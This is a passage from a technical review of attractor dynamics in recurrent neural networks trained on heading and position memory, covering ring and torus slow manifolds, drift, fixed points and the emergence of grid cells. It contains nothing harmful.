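In the two-unit network with w = 1.01, the greatest speed along the line is about 0.007. This gives an upper bound on drift of about 0.07 after 10 units of time, while the actual average drift is about 0.03. After 200 units the bound equals the length of the whole line, about 1.4, so it is no longer informative.

### Rings built by hand

Except in special cases, perturbing a ring attractor leaves either a slow cycle or equal numbers of alternating stable and saddle points. If the drift keeps the same direction all the way around the ring, the state circles forever. Otherwise, the drift reverses direction an even number of times around the ring, with a fixed point at each reversal.

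Ságodi and colleagues tested this on the fly heading model of Noorman and colleagues, whose equation appears in the previous section, with six neurons, J_E = 4 and J_I = −2.4. Its resting states form a hexagon in state space. Along each side three neurons are active, with preferred headings 60 degrees apart. Feedback for a displacement along the side has a strength of

(J_E / 6)(sin² 60° + sin² 0° + sin² 60°) = J_E / 4

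This cancels the leak exactly when J_E is 4. Each side is then a bounded line attractor, much like the two-unit one, and needs the same precision.

Adding small random numbers to the weights collapsed the hexagon to between 2 and 12 fixed points. With the direction of the change fixed, the count stayed the same over a range of sizes, as expected if the motion is ε g(c). A slow cycle appeared only when the change was chosen exactly.

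Other hand-built rings are imperfect from the start. A common model of the heading bump, in which connection strength falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, has as many stable points as neurons and an equal number of saddle points. Another design, which uses recurrent weights of rank two, produces an exact ring only if the network is infinitely large. Simulated networks of this kind settled at a few stable points arranged in a ring, and very small ones lost the ring and kept only a plane on which activity changes slowly.

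Another method chooses the weights so that a few points on the ring have specified eigenvalues. One ten-unit network that Ságodi and colleagues built this way had a ring, but displacements of only 0.00001 in directions outside the ring's plane typically sent the state away from the ring. A ring-shaped set of slow points is therefore not enough for a memory to withstand noise.

### Rings found by training

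Theory shows that systems close to a continuous attractor have slow manifolds, but not that training leads to such systems. Ságodi and colleagues therefore trained networks on two tasks that require remembering an angle. In the integration task, the network had to keep track of its heading for 256 steps, much as in the task Cueva and colleagues used. In the saccade task, named after the quick eye movements animals make in the laboratory version, the network received the position of a target on a circle and had to report that position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. Each saccade trial lasted 512 steps.

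They used five types of network: plain recurrent networks with three response curves (rectified linear, tanh and rectified tanh), LSTMs and GRUs. They trained ten networks of each type at each of three sizes, 64, 128 and 256 units, but halved the number of units in the LSTMs to keep the number of weights similar. Training took 5,000 updates, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every unit at every step. Not every network learned its task. They analyzed memory errors on the integration task only in networks whose normalized error was below 1 per cent.

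Their method for finding the ring differs from the search for slow points that Sussillo and Barak introduced. They ran 1,024 trajectories without noise for 16 times the length of a trial and kept the parts where the state moved at less than a thousandth of its highest speed. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through states selected from these parts and checked which way the state drifted at 1,024 points along it. There is a stable point where the drift converges from both sides and a saddle point where it diverges. This makes it possible to compare networks with different numbers of fixed points, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to leave out of their comparison.

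Every solution identified had a slow manifold with the same shape as the remembered variable. Most had a ring of alternating stable and saddle points, and the number of points varied widely between networks. A few networks had slow cycles. In one example from the saccade task, the state circled on a torus around a ring that repelled it. In two trained networks whose eigenvalues were plotted around the ring, the largest stayed near zero, positive in some places and negative in others, while the next largest was clearly lower. Networks trained to track two headings at once had a slow torus instead of a ring.

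Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that two features of their experiment made rings likely. The network's output was a linear function of its state, which restricts the solutions that training can find. Training also included noise, which penalizes networks that are slow to correct displacements off the ring and so favours the separation of time scales that the theory requires. Earlier work shows that noise can make a difference. The network that Mante and colleagues trained without internal noise, and with only strong evidence, formed a saddle point instead of a line. Rings are the usual solution under the training conditions that Ságodi and colleagues used, but other conditions may produce different solutions.

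### Longer delays

Over the 256 steps used in training, the integration networks' average memory error stayed below the bound of time multiplied by greatest speed. Over much longer times, the average error depended more on the number of fixed points and was roughly inversely proportional to it. Two networks could therefore perform equally well on trials of the trained length but very differently on longer ones.

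An invented ring shows why. Let the heading drift according to

dθ/dt = −a sin(Nθ)

This ring has N evenly spaced stable points, with a saddle point midway between each neighboring pair, and the state moves along it at a maximum speed of a. The table compares rings with two and eight stable points when a is 0.01 degrees per step. It gives the average error over all starting headings, without noise.

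| Steps | Bound | Two stable points | Eight stable points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.6° | 1.6° | 1.6° |
| 2,560 | 25.6° | 15.6° | 10.1° |
| 25,600 | none (over 180°) | 45° | 11° |

No accuracy test at 256 steps would distinguish the two rings. Eventually each state reaches the nearest stable point, and the average error levels off at 90 degrees divided by N, the number of stable points. In effect, the network rounds each heading to one of N values, so the state's position carries log₂ N bits, or 1 bit for the ring with two stable points and 3 bits for the ring with eight.

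If a ring has no fixed points and every heading drifts at the same 0.01 degrees per step, the error grows to 180 degrees after 18,000 steps and returns to zero after 36,000. But the headings never merge, so someone who knew the elapsed time and the drift speed could still work out the original heading.

### Are these rings continuous attractors?

Ságodi and colleagues propose calling all these rings approximate continuous attractors. They give four conditions: a smooth and approximately one-to-one match between activity and stored value, slow drift, resistance to noise in the state, and resistance to small changes in the dynamics. Any network that meets all four is close to a continuous attractor in the sense of the converse theorem. They note that working memory typically has to last up to a few tens of seconds, so a drift that takes 1,000 seconds or more has no practical effect. In *Bringing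 back Continuous Attractors*, a blog post on the same work, Memming compares the exact attractor to a Platonic idea, useful because real networks lie near it.

One alternative is to treat the separate stable points as the mechanism, since they are where the state ends up. The rounding can even help, because a state settled at a stable point drifts less under noise than a state on a flat ring. Ságodi and colleagues note that their fixed-point rings are consistent with reports that persistent brain activity relies on discrete attractors.

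The invented ring suggests that "continuous attractor" is a faithful description for delays of the trained length, and "discrete attractors" for delays about a hundred times as long. With eight stable points, the state must travel 11 degrees on average to reach one, and after 256 steps it has moved an average of 1.6 degrees. During a trial, the memory depends on the drift being slow, and the location of the stable points hardly matters. If an experimenter pushed the state 5 degrees along the ring, the remembered heading would change by roughly 5 degrees, as it would on a continuous attractor. After 25,600 steps, the same push would usually have no effect, because the state would reach the same stable point with or without it.

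Another alternative has no resting states. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, ask what a network needs to learn a link between events far apart in time. All three also worked on the 2024 study of approximate continuous attractors, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

Gradient-based training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the final error. If the error appears long after the event, the gradient has to pass back through every step in between. It survives only if a small difference in the early state still makes a difference at the end. Park and colleagues show that the gradient and the forward effect of a small disturbance shrink or grow together.

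Stable points are therefore good for storing a memory but poor for learning. A network with two stable points can remember one bit indefinitely, because a state stays in the basin it started in. But two states in the same basin converge, so the training signal decays toward zero. In the invented ring with eight stable points, a small difference near a stable point shrinks to 70 per cent of its size over 256 steps and to 3 per cent over 2,560. A continuous attractor would preserve the difference, but almost any change in the weights destroys the attractor.

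Park and colleagues propose oscillations as a solution that avoids both problems. Suppose the state travels round a stable cycle, and its phase φ (its position on the cycle) advances as

φ(t) = φ₀ + ωt

A disturbance off the cycle dies away, but a shift along it lasts, so the difference between two starting phases never changes. Small changes to the weights alter the cycle's shape and speed without removing it. A state that combines several oscillations with unrelated periods moves on a torus, and this motion is called quasi-periodic. Park and colleagues conjecture that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors are the only structures that are robust and also keep learning signals from vanishing or exploding. Their method of setting initial weights, based on this idea, outperformed standard methods on tasks that depend on timing. They also describe a network that integrates and stores heading,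 and can hold a steady bump of activity, without a ring attractor.

Robust learning signals do not guarantee an accurate memory, though. Recovering φ₀ requires subtracting ωt, and therefore knowing the cycle's speed, ω. If a change in the weights makes the oscillation 1 per cent faster than the ω used in the subtraction, the recovered value shifts by 3.6 degrees per cycle, or a full turn after 100 cycles. This error grows in proportion to time, like the bound for a slow ring, although the oscillation never merges different values.

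The 2024 experiment is not a fair test of this proposal, because its linear readout had to give a steady sine and cosine, which favours states that stay still or move slowly. A network that stored the heading as the phase of a fast oscillation would need a readout that cancels the rotation, and Ságodi and colleagues note that this readout may have to be nonlinear. The circling solutions they found still fit their account, because the heading depends on which cycle the state is on, and motion around the cycle does not affect the output.

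### Can the design of the network flatten the ring?

The number of fixed points may depend on the type of network as well as on chance. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, trained networks with divisive normalization, a mechanism widespread in the cortex in which the combined activity of other cells divides a neuron's input. Their network has an excitatory population R and an inhibitory population G:

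τ_R dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I) / (η + G)

τ_G dG/dt = −G + W f(R)

The matrices J and W contain positive weights, f is the response curve, I is the input, and η is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. If f is rectified linear and all the activity doubles, J f(R) doubles, and G doubles soon afterwards. When G is large compared with η, the ratio hardly changes, so the leak −R brings the activity back down. Division therefore keeps overall activity steady without precise tuning, but it does not by itself make the ring flat.

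They used the same two tasks as Ságodi and colleagues, with some details changed, and compared their network with GRUs and LSTMs. They trained five networks in each configuration. They called a fixed point marginal if the largest absolute eigenvalue of its Jacobian was within 0.001 of 1, so that displacements there hardly grow or shrink.

In the saccade task, the great majority of fixed points in the networks with division were marginal. The GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn this task at every learning rate tried, so they could not be compared. In the integration task, the GRUs and LSTMs had alternating stable and saddle points. The networks with division had more saddle points than stable ones, along with some marginal points and slow cycles.

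"Marginal" is a loose label. The analysis locates fixed points where the drift reverses direction, so it finds separate points even when it calls them marginal. At the tolerance of 0.001, the time constant is about 1,000 steps, so a displacement would shrink to 67 per cent of its size over the longest delay of 400 steps. In the invented ring, the eigenvalues along the ring are about 0.9997 and 1.0003 at the fixed points if there are two stable points, and 0.9986 and 1.0014 if there are eight. By the 0.001 tolerance, all the fixed points on the first ring are marginal and none on the second are. Yet the two rings are equally accurate at 256 steps, and the first, supposedly flatter ring ends up with four times the error.

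The surplus of saddle points also needs explaining, because stable and saddle points alternate in equal numbers on an attracting ring. Some stable points may have fallen within the tolerance and been classified as marginal, or some points may repel states away from the ring.

The speed of the drift is a better measure, and the networks with division did well on it. In the saccade task, their greatest speed was between 0.0001 and 0.001 per step on an output circle of radius 1. At those speeds, the upper bound on the average error over 400 steps is 2 to 23 degrees. In the integration task, they drifted more slowly than the GRUs and LSTMs. About 90 per cent of them formed a reliable ring, compared with fewer than half of the gated networks, though Gu and colleagues counted a ring as reliable if slow points covered only a quarter of the headings. The networks with division were only modestly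 accurate. The 128-unit version had a normalized error of about 2.8 per cent on the integration task, above the 1 per cent cut-off in the 2024 analysis, although the turning signals and the test differed.

To test whether the division itself was responsible, Gu and colleagues subtracted G from the input instead of dividing the input by G. In the saccade task, the subtractive networks also had mostly marginal points. In the integration task, their rings broke up into many stable points, yet within a trial they were about as accurate as the networks with division, and sometimes slightly more accurate. Division therefore isn't needed to produce a nearly flat ring for holding a fixed value, but it does make the ring flatter when the network has to keep updating the value.

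The flatter ring did worse over longer runs of the integration task. When Gu and colleagues ran the networks for up to 2,048 steps, eight times the trained length, the errors of the divisive networks kept growing as the state drifted along the ring. The subtractive and gated networks made a small rounding error, but then their stable points held the state and limited further error. In the saccade task, however, the errors of the divisive and subtractive networks grew almost identically.

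## Networks trained to track position

Position is harder to store than heading. It has two coordinates, and it doesn't return to its starting value after a fixed distance, so a network with a limited number of units can't give every place in the world its own resting state. The grid cells described at the start avoid this limit because their code repeats. Since 2018, several groups have trained recurrent networks to track position, and some of these networks developed units like grid cells and a torus of slow states. Researchers still disagree about how much of this structure comes from the task and how much from the experimental setup.

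### Why grid cells trace a torus

Each grid cell fires at places that form a triangular lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation that differ only in how far they are shifted. The module's state therefore depends only on the animal's position within one tile of the lattice. The tile is a parallelogram whose opposite edges correspond to the same states, and joining those edges gives a torus.

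A single module can't distinguish two places one lattice step apart, but several modules together can. In one dimension, modules that repeat every 30, 40 and 50 centimetres return to the same joint state only after 600 centimetres. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) notes that this range grows exponentially with the number of modules, and that updating the position after a movement takes only an addition within each module. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity* (2025) reconstructs an animal's path from recordings of just one module by counting how often its state goes round the torus, without any external information about position. The reconstructed path matches the true one up to an affine transformation, such as a shift, rotation or stretch.

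Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many hundreds of grid cells at once and used persistent homology to test whether their activity formed a torus. This method places a small ball around each recorded state, grows the balls until they overlap, and tracks which holes last longest. A ring produces one lasting loop, and a torus produces two loops and an enclosed cavity. The activity of each grid-cell module formed a torus, and positions on it corresponded to the animal's positions in the room.

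Because of their firing patterns, grid cells that share a lattice trace a torus as the animal explores, even if they only relay signals computed elsewhere. Stronger evidence for an attractor is that each cell kept its place on the torus across environments and during sleep, when the animal's location no longer drives the cells. Gardner and colleagues point out that attractor models predict this and feedforward alternatives don't. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn, in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, found that activity covered the same torus when animals ran on a wheel with their heads fixed as when they foraged in the open. Such recordings show two of the three signs of an attractor that Khona and Fiete look for, confinement to a few states and persistence, but don't show whether activity returns to those states after a perturbation.

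### A torus wired by hand

Researchers usually compare trained networks with a model that Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete published in 2009. Its cells lie on a two-dimensional sheet, and a cell's place on the sheet is unrelated to any location in the room. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, describe the wiring of such models as centre-surround, which is the ring attractor's local excitation and distant inhibition spread over a sheet. Khona and Fiete explain that this wiring makes uniform activity unstable, because any cell that becomes slightly more active excites its neighbours and suppresses cells farther away. The activity breaks up into bumps in a hexagonal arrangement. As on a ring, the wiring is uniform, so the whole pattern can rest in any shifted position. A shift by one bump spacing reproduces the original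 pattern, so the resting states form a torus.

Nearby cells need not actually excite one another. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* notes that the stellate cells in layer II of the entorhinal cortex, where many grid cells lie, affect one another almost entirely through inhibitory cells, and that this inhibition is enough for an attractor network to form grids.

A second mechanism has to move the pattern when the animal moves. Suppose the sheet holds four copies of the pattern, one for each compass direction e. A cell in the copy for direction e sends its output to cells a distance l farther along in that direction. When the animal moves with velocity v, the cell's output changes by a factor of 1 + a(e·v), where a is a constant. If f(z) is the input that one unshifted copy would send to point z on the sheet, the total input is

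Σₑ (1 + a e·v) f(z − l e) ≈ 4 f(z) − 2 a l v·∇f(z) ≈ 4 f(z − ½ a l v)

The input is the same pattern, displaced by ½ a l v. The activity follows its input with time constant τ, so the pattern moves at a velocity of a l v/(2τ), which is proportional to the animal's velocity and the same at every point on the torus. With a|v| = 0.1, l = 2 cells and τ = 10 ms, the pattern moves 10 cells per second. If neighbouring bumps are 20 cells apart and the pattern moves in the direction from one to the next, it repeats every two seconds. An animal walking at 20 centimetres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time, which would be the distance between neighbouring firing fields of a cell.

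A torus that integrates movement therefore needs a pattern that is equally stable in every shifted position, and a push that depends on velocity but not on the current position. The cells that provide this push are conjunctive, meaning that they respond to a combination of position and direction. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of grid cell theories, reports that layer III of the entorhinal cortex contains such cells, and that connections between layers II and III, estimated from spike timing, match the displaced wiring. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made version of the model in the Python library mentioned earlier.

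### Networks that learned to report position

In a typical training task, a simulated animal wanders around a square room. The network receives the animal's starting position, then only its velocity at each step, and must report the animal's current position. Three studies used different versions of this task and found different kinds of units.

Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained a recurrent network in 2018 to output the x and y coordinates of a position. Its units could have positive or negative activity. Some developed firing fields in a lattice, usually a square one, and others fired in parallel bands.

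In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network with LSTM units to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires in one part of the room. Grid-like units appeared in a layer between the recurrent units and the output. The units in this layer had no connections to one another, and training randomly silenced some of them at each step.

Sorscher, Mel, Ganguli and Ocko published a simpler network in 2019 and extended the work in 2023. Its 4,096 recurrent units receive the velocity and drive the place-cell outputs directly, so the units under study are the same ones that could hold an attractor. The table compares the three networks.

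| Network | Input | Target output | Units after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Movement | x and y coordinates | Square grids and bands |
| Banino and colleagues | Movement | Place cells | Irregular, patchy grids |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Velocity | Place cells with an inhibitory surround | Regular hexagonal grids, among less regular units |

To measure how hexagonal a unit's firing map is, researchers compute its autocorrelogram, which shows how well the map matches shifted copies of itself, and correlate this with rotated versions. A common formula for the grid score is

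(r₆₀ + r₁₂₀)/2 − (r₃₀ + r₉₀ + r₁₅₀)/3

where r₆₀ is the correlation after a rotation of 60 degrees, and so on. A hexagonal lattice matches itself at 60 and 120 degrees and scores high. A square lattice matches itself at 90 degrees, so r₃₀, r₆₀, r₁₂₀ and r₁₅₀ all have the same value r, and the score is (r − 1)/3, which is never positive. A random patchy map can score above zero by chance, however. Sorscher and colleagues found that the units of Banino's network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. When they removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out of the training room, the activity of Banino's units usually froze at its value at the boundary.

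Switching the simpler network to rectified units, whose activity can't be negative, produced hexagonal grids. Adding a penalty on large recurrent weights helped the network keep track of position beyond the walls of the training room, but training failed when the penalty was too strong. Networks with and without rectified units reached a low error inside the room, so accurate tracking there does not require hexagonal grids.

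### Where the hexagons come from

Sorscher and colleagues explain the grids by separating out a smaller problem that all these networks have in common, which is to produce the place-cell outputs from a few units through one layer of connections. Let each column of the matrix P be the firing map of one place cell, and let the vector g be the firing map of one unit, scaled to length 1. The best map minimizes

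|P − g gᵀP|² + (penalty for negative values in g)

Because g has length 1, the first term equals |P|² − gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ. Each entry of Σ measures how similar the place-cell activity is at two positions. The first term is smallest when gᵀΣg is largest, which happens when g is an eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue.

If the place cells cover the room evenly, the similarity of two positions depends only on the displacement between them. The eigenvectors are then approximately plane waves, and the eigenvalue of each wave is its strength in the similarity function. The shape of the place fields determines which waves are strongest. Take a field made of a narrow Gaussian of width s₁ minus a broad one of width s₂, with equal total weight. The eigenvalue for waves of spatial frequency k is proportional to

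(exp(−s₁²k²/2) − exp(−s₂²k²/2))²

This is zero at k = 0 and largest where k² = 4 ln(s₂/s₁)/(s₂² − s₁²). Waves with this frequency are equally good in every direction, so the best frequencies form a ring. With widths of 10 and 20 centimetres, the best waves are 65 centimetres long, and a hexagonal grid made from them has fields about 75 centimetres apart. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. A plain Gaussian field has no such ring, because its strongest frequency is zero.

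The room also affects which patterns form. If the place fields are broad, only a few of the favoured long waves fit between the walls. These waves run parallel to the walls and combine into square grids. Narrower fields allow waves in many directions, which combine into irregular patterns unless another factor selects among them.

In the third case, the constraint that activity cannot be negative determines the pattern. The table compares patterns made of one, two or three waves with aligned peaks, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

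| Pattern | Waves | Highest value | Lowest value | Mean of the cubed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Square grid | 2, at right angles | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Hexagonal grid | 3, at 60 degrees to one another | 2.45 | −1.22 | 0.82 |

The hexagonal pattern violates the rule least because it has tall peaks and shallow troughs. It is the sum of three waves of equal wavelength whose frequency vectors add up to zero, which is possible only if the vectors form an equilateral triangle. The product of the three waves then has a positive average, which raises the mean of the pattern's cubed values. Sorscher and colleagues prove that the penalty favours such triples.

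Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on three architectures. Broad place fields gave square grids in all of them. Fields with an inhibitory surround gave irregular patterns, and adding a nonnegativity constraint to the surround gave hexagonal grids. One of the architectures was a feedforward network that doesn't track movement. As they acknowledge, hexagonal units are therefore not evidence that a network integrates its own movements.

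Path integration does explain a different property of grid cells, their shared orientation. Dorrell and Whittington report that models without it produce two groups of grids rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, whereas real modules have a single orientation. To see why, consider a wave with frequency vector k when the animal moves by d:

cos(k·(x + d)) = cos(k·d) cos(k·x) − sin(k·d) sin(k·x)

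A movement d rotates the pair (cos k·x, sin k·x) by the angle k·d, whatever the animal's position x. The network needs a separate mechanism to rotate each wave, so it needs fewer mechanisms if all its units are built from the same three waves. Sharing these waves also gives the units the same orientation. The three pairs occupy six dimensions of state space, but the third frequency vector is a combination of the other two, so only two phases are free, and these form a torus.

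### The torus in the trained network

Sorscher and colleagues looked for resting states using the slow-point search that Sussillo and Barak introduced. They found many activity patterns that stayed stable for long periods. In a six-dimensional subspace, these patterns lay along a torus, and three projections of it showed rings that corresponded to movement at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in the room. Persistent homology in the full state space detected the two loops and the cavity expected of a torus. The same search for a toroidal subspace found none in smoothed random maps.

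The torus does not close exactly, because in the full space of 4,096 units the state returns only approximately to its earlier value after one lattice step. The match is better among the most grid-like units alone. Some mismatch is necessary, since if every unit repeated perfectly, the network would give the same output at all places one lattice step apart, although the place cells differ there. The slow states therefore form something closer to a sheet that winds round and nearly meets itself. The search also doesn't distinguish a continuum from a row of closely spaced resting points, the ambiguity described in the previous section.

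The mechanism that holds and moves the state was invisible in individual connections. Sorscher and colleagues arranged the units on a sheet according to the phases of their firing maps. The connections of single units showed no structure on this sheet, but their average had the centre-surround shape of the hand-built models. In a hand-built network, the connections fall into four groups displaced in four directions. In the trained network, the displacements formed a single cluster around zero. The total push on unit i was still correct. Linearizing the network gives it as

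Δᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ r′ⱼ (Mⱼₓ vₓ + Mⱼᵧ vᵧ)

where r′ⱼ is the slope of unit j's response curve and M contains the velocity input weights. Added up over all units, this raised activity on the leading edge of each bump and lowered it on the trailing edge. The angle between the push and the torus was roughly constant over the whole torus, as accurate tracking requires.

Sorscher and colleagues used the units of their trained network to predict the firing maps of 778 entorhinal cells recorded in rats, including cells with irregular maps. The predictions were nearly as accurate as those made from another animal's cells. However, random maps with the same mean and covariance as the recordings predicted the cells as well as the network did, so the match doesn't show that rats and the network use the same mechanism.

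### The dispute over the targets

In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the claim that grid cells emerge from training on path integration. Dorrell and Whittington, who review the exchange, discuss the objection that hexagonal grids appear only for finely tuned parameters. They find this interesting but don't think it defeats the claim, because the brain could use those parameters. They consider the choice of training target a more serious problem. Place cells with an inhibitory surround fit recordings from the hippocampus less well than plain Gaussian ones, and many more realistic targets don't produce grids. The formula above shows why the target matters, since the surround creates the ring of favoured frequencies and its width sets the grid's spacing.

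Sorscher and colleagues replied with a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and colleagues published two more papers in response. In their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues describe the place-cell targets as a way to explore possible networks, not as a model of development. They add that any stable spatial responses with the same correlations between places would also produce grids. This makes the result less dependent on place cells specifically, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because critics say the brain lacks the required correlations.

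Later work supports the view that modeling choices matter. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), 58 recurrent units had a grid score above 0.3, and changing one component of the model reduced this to 3. In another variant, with a trainable constant offset in each unit, no unit met the standard criteria, though place cells still appeared. The count also depends heavily on the threshold, since 542 units passed at 0.1.

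Path integration alone is not sufficient for hexagonal grids. Cueva and Wei's network tracked position with mostly square grids, and the network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* did so without grid cells. Hexagonal grids can also emerge without the disputed targets. Dorrell and Whittington describe a later network by Schaeffer and colleagues whose recurrent weights change with each movement. Its training rewarded states that preserve small distances in the room, keep different places apart and use little capacity. It developed several modules of hexagonal grid cells, and the cells within each module shared an orientation. The dispute is therefore about which assumptions to add to path integration, and different sets can lead to the same cells. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that three are enough: the code must support path integration, represent position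 precisely enough for a nonlinear decoder, and keep activity low and nonnegative.

The case for a torus is more general than the case for hexagonal firing maps. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that movements in a plane add up in any order and can be undone, so the states that represent them should form a group with the same properties. Firing rates are limited, so the group must be compact, and the only connected, compact groups of this kind are tori. When they forced a small feedforward network's activity onto a torus, hexagonal maps appeared only if the torus had an intermediate size. A smaller torus gave diffuse maps, and a larger one gave square maps. But the argument for a torus assumes a code without edges. A network that tracks position only inside a closed room can use a flat sheet with edges, and one such network is described below.

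### Bands instead of conjunctive cells

Training may produce the same kinds of cells as the hand-built models without producing the same mechanism. Dorrell and Whittington found no report of a trained model that integrates movement with conjunctive grid cells, as the hand-built models do. Networks whose weights change with each movement can't be used to test for this mechanism, because they have no separate cells for velocity. In ordinary recurrent networks, a different group of cells seems to integrate movement.

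Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a network of the Sorscher type in three rooms with different place-cell layouts. They found 604 units, out of 4,096, whose joint activity formed a torus in every room. Most of these fired in parallel bands. Only 56 were also among the 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance. Removing the most grid-like units harmed tracking about as much as removing random units, but removing the band-like ones did much more damage. Removing 50 band-like units left the torus in place, though one of its holes became less distinct. Removing 200 eliminated the torus and almost all of the network's ability to track position.

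Sorscher and colleagues had reported that removing the most grid-like units greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect. The two experiments used different controls and different training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Both results could hold if the band-like units have middling grid scores, because few of them would then be among the most or least grid-like units.

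Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, cut the connections between groups of units and traced a hierarchy. Velocity signals first reach the band cells, band and grid cells then track position together, and the grid cells produce the output. Each set of band cells acts as a ring attractor for movement in one direction. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the positions of the states on two such rings, then

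dφ₁/dt = k₁·v

dφ₂/dt = k₂·v

These are two copies of the heading equation, each using speed along one direction in place of turning speed. Two independent rings form a torus, so the activity has the same shape in this design as in a single sheet with a moving pattern. Damaging cells could distinguish the two designs. If the network stores position on two rings, damage to one set of band cells should impair tracking in one direction and spare the other, whereas damage to a single sheet should affect every direction.

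Dorrell and Whittington call the difference between trained networks and the brain an open puzzle. Xu and colleagues responded to the review in a version dated June 2026. They assign conjunctive cells to the level of circuits and do not explain them.

### How much the leak matters

The networks of the Sorscher type recompute their whole state at each step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, instead let each unit keep part of its previous activity:

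r(t+1) = (1 − α) r(t) + α φ(W r(t) + W_in v(t))

Here φ is the response curve, W and W_in are the recurrent and input weights, and α = 1 gives the original network. Without a leak, the average grid score was 0.334. The score was lower for α up to 0.6 and higher for α between 0.6 and 1. With weak noise in the velocity signal, it peaked at about 0.50, with the best values of α between 0.90 and 0.95.

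The leak improved accuracy only slightly when the input was clean. Over 20 steps, the average position error was 5.05 centimetres with α = 0.95 and 5.50 centimetres without a leak. Zhang and colleagues call this a mean squared error, but their formula averages distances. The leak helped more as they added noise, which fits their explanation that it smooths out rapid fluctuations.

The leak contributes little to the memory itself. If the recurrent feedback alone multiplies a displacement by λ at each step, adding the leak changes the factor to 1 − α + αλ. With α = 0.95, a λ of 0.98 gives a factor of 0.981, so the displacement decays almost as quickly as it would without the leak. A displacement that the feedback alone would remove in one step (λ = 0) instead shrinks to 5 per cent of its size. With α = 0.5, the two factors would be 0.99 and 0.5, so the network would drift more slowly along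 the torus but also correct errors off it much more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the torus was clearer with a leak, with a distinct central hole in all three projections and longer-lasting loops. They took the states for the loop analysis from average firing maps recorded while the animal moved, so the analysis shows that the activity has the shape of a torus, but not that the states stay fixed when the velocity is zero.

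### Other tasks, other attractors

Animals need to find food or get home but rarely need to report their coordinates. A network trained to find food or get home may store something different from one trained to report coordinates. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Ian Hawes and Matthew Nolan trained simulated agents to run along a track, stop in a reward zone and continue to the end. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its position from its speed.

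While the agent was stopped without a reward, the network had a line attractor that held the current position. While the agent moved, the network instead had a single resting state ahead of the represented position, so the network's state kept moving toward it without reaching it.

Hawes and Nolan also tested whether the network uses this position signal. They fixed activity along its two main directions at the values for a particular place on the track and let everything else run freely. With the values for places far from the reward, the agent never stopped. With the values for places in or just before the reward zone, it stopped everywhere along the track. This is the most direct evidence from the position-tracking networks that the stored value controls behaviour.

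A line doesn't explain the agent's precision, though. Hawes and Nolan split the recurrent weight matrix into components of decreasing strength. The two strongest carried the position signal, and the first five were enough to earn more than 75 per cent of the rewards, but earning more than 99 per cent took at least 224. When the speed changed suddenly, the full network tracked position incorrectly for one step and corrected the error on the next. A network cut down to the two strongest components didn't correct it. The many weak components therefore keep the state accurate, especially at speeds the agent had not experienced in training.

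In *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors*, Tie Xu and Omri Barak asked whether different attractors suit different tasks. Their agent had to reach a hidden reward in a square arena of 15 by 15 cells and could see only the eight cells around it. They first trained the recurrent weights of 512-unit networks while the agent wandered at random without reward. Some networks, called PosNets, learned to output the agent's position, and others, called MemNets, learned to output the last wall it had touched. A third group, the RandNets, kept their random weights. They then froze the recurrent weights and trained only the outputs on each task, so the attractors were in place before training on the task began.

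PosNets had a smooth sheet of slow states on which position varied continuously. The sheet also depended on the last wall touched, so it was roughly four plane attractors, one per wall. It was not a torus and did not have to be, because the arena had edges and the walls corrected the network's position estimate. Position decoding improved as the agent touched more walls. MemNets had four slow points, one per wall, and RandNets had no slow states.

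The seven tasks used different versions of the arena. In some, obstacles appeared at random places, which changes the route to the reward but not its position. In others, the arena was stretched, which changes distances but not the order of landmarks. PosNets did better with obstacles, and MemNets did better in stretched arenas. A principal component analysis of the scores separated the tasks in the same way, along a component with weights of −0.49 for bar-shaped obstacles, −0.21 for the basic arena, and 0.74 for an arena stretched in both directions.

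The difference in attractors may explain the difference in performance, but Xu and Barak did not push the state along the sheet or between the points to test this. Across all the networks, the share of activity that encoded position or the last wall predicted performance on the corresponding tasks, and this measure doesn't depend on the slow states. Some RandNets also performed reasonably well with only a short-lived trace of the last wall.

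Networks trained end to end on a task, without the first stage, failed on all the tasks with stretched arenas. Xu and Barak got the best balance by joining a PosNet to a MemNet and adding a selector that learned which of the two to rely on at each moment. The combined network handled both kinds of task more flexibly than any single network they trained.

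## Line attractors inferred from brain recordings

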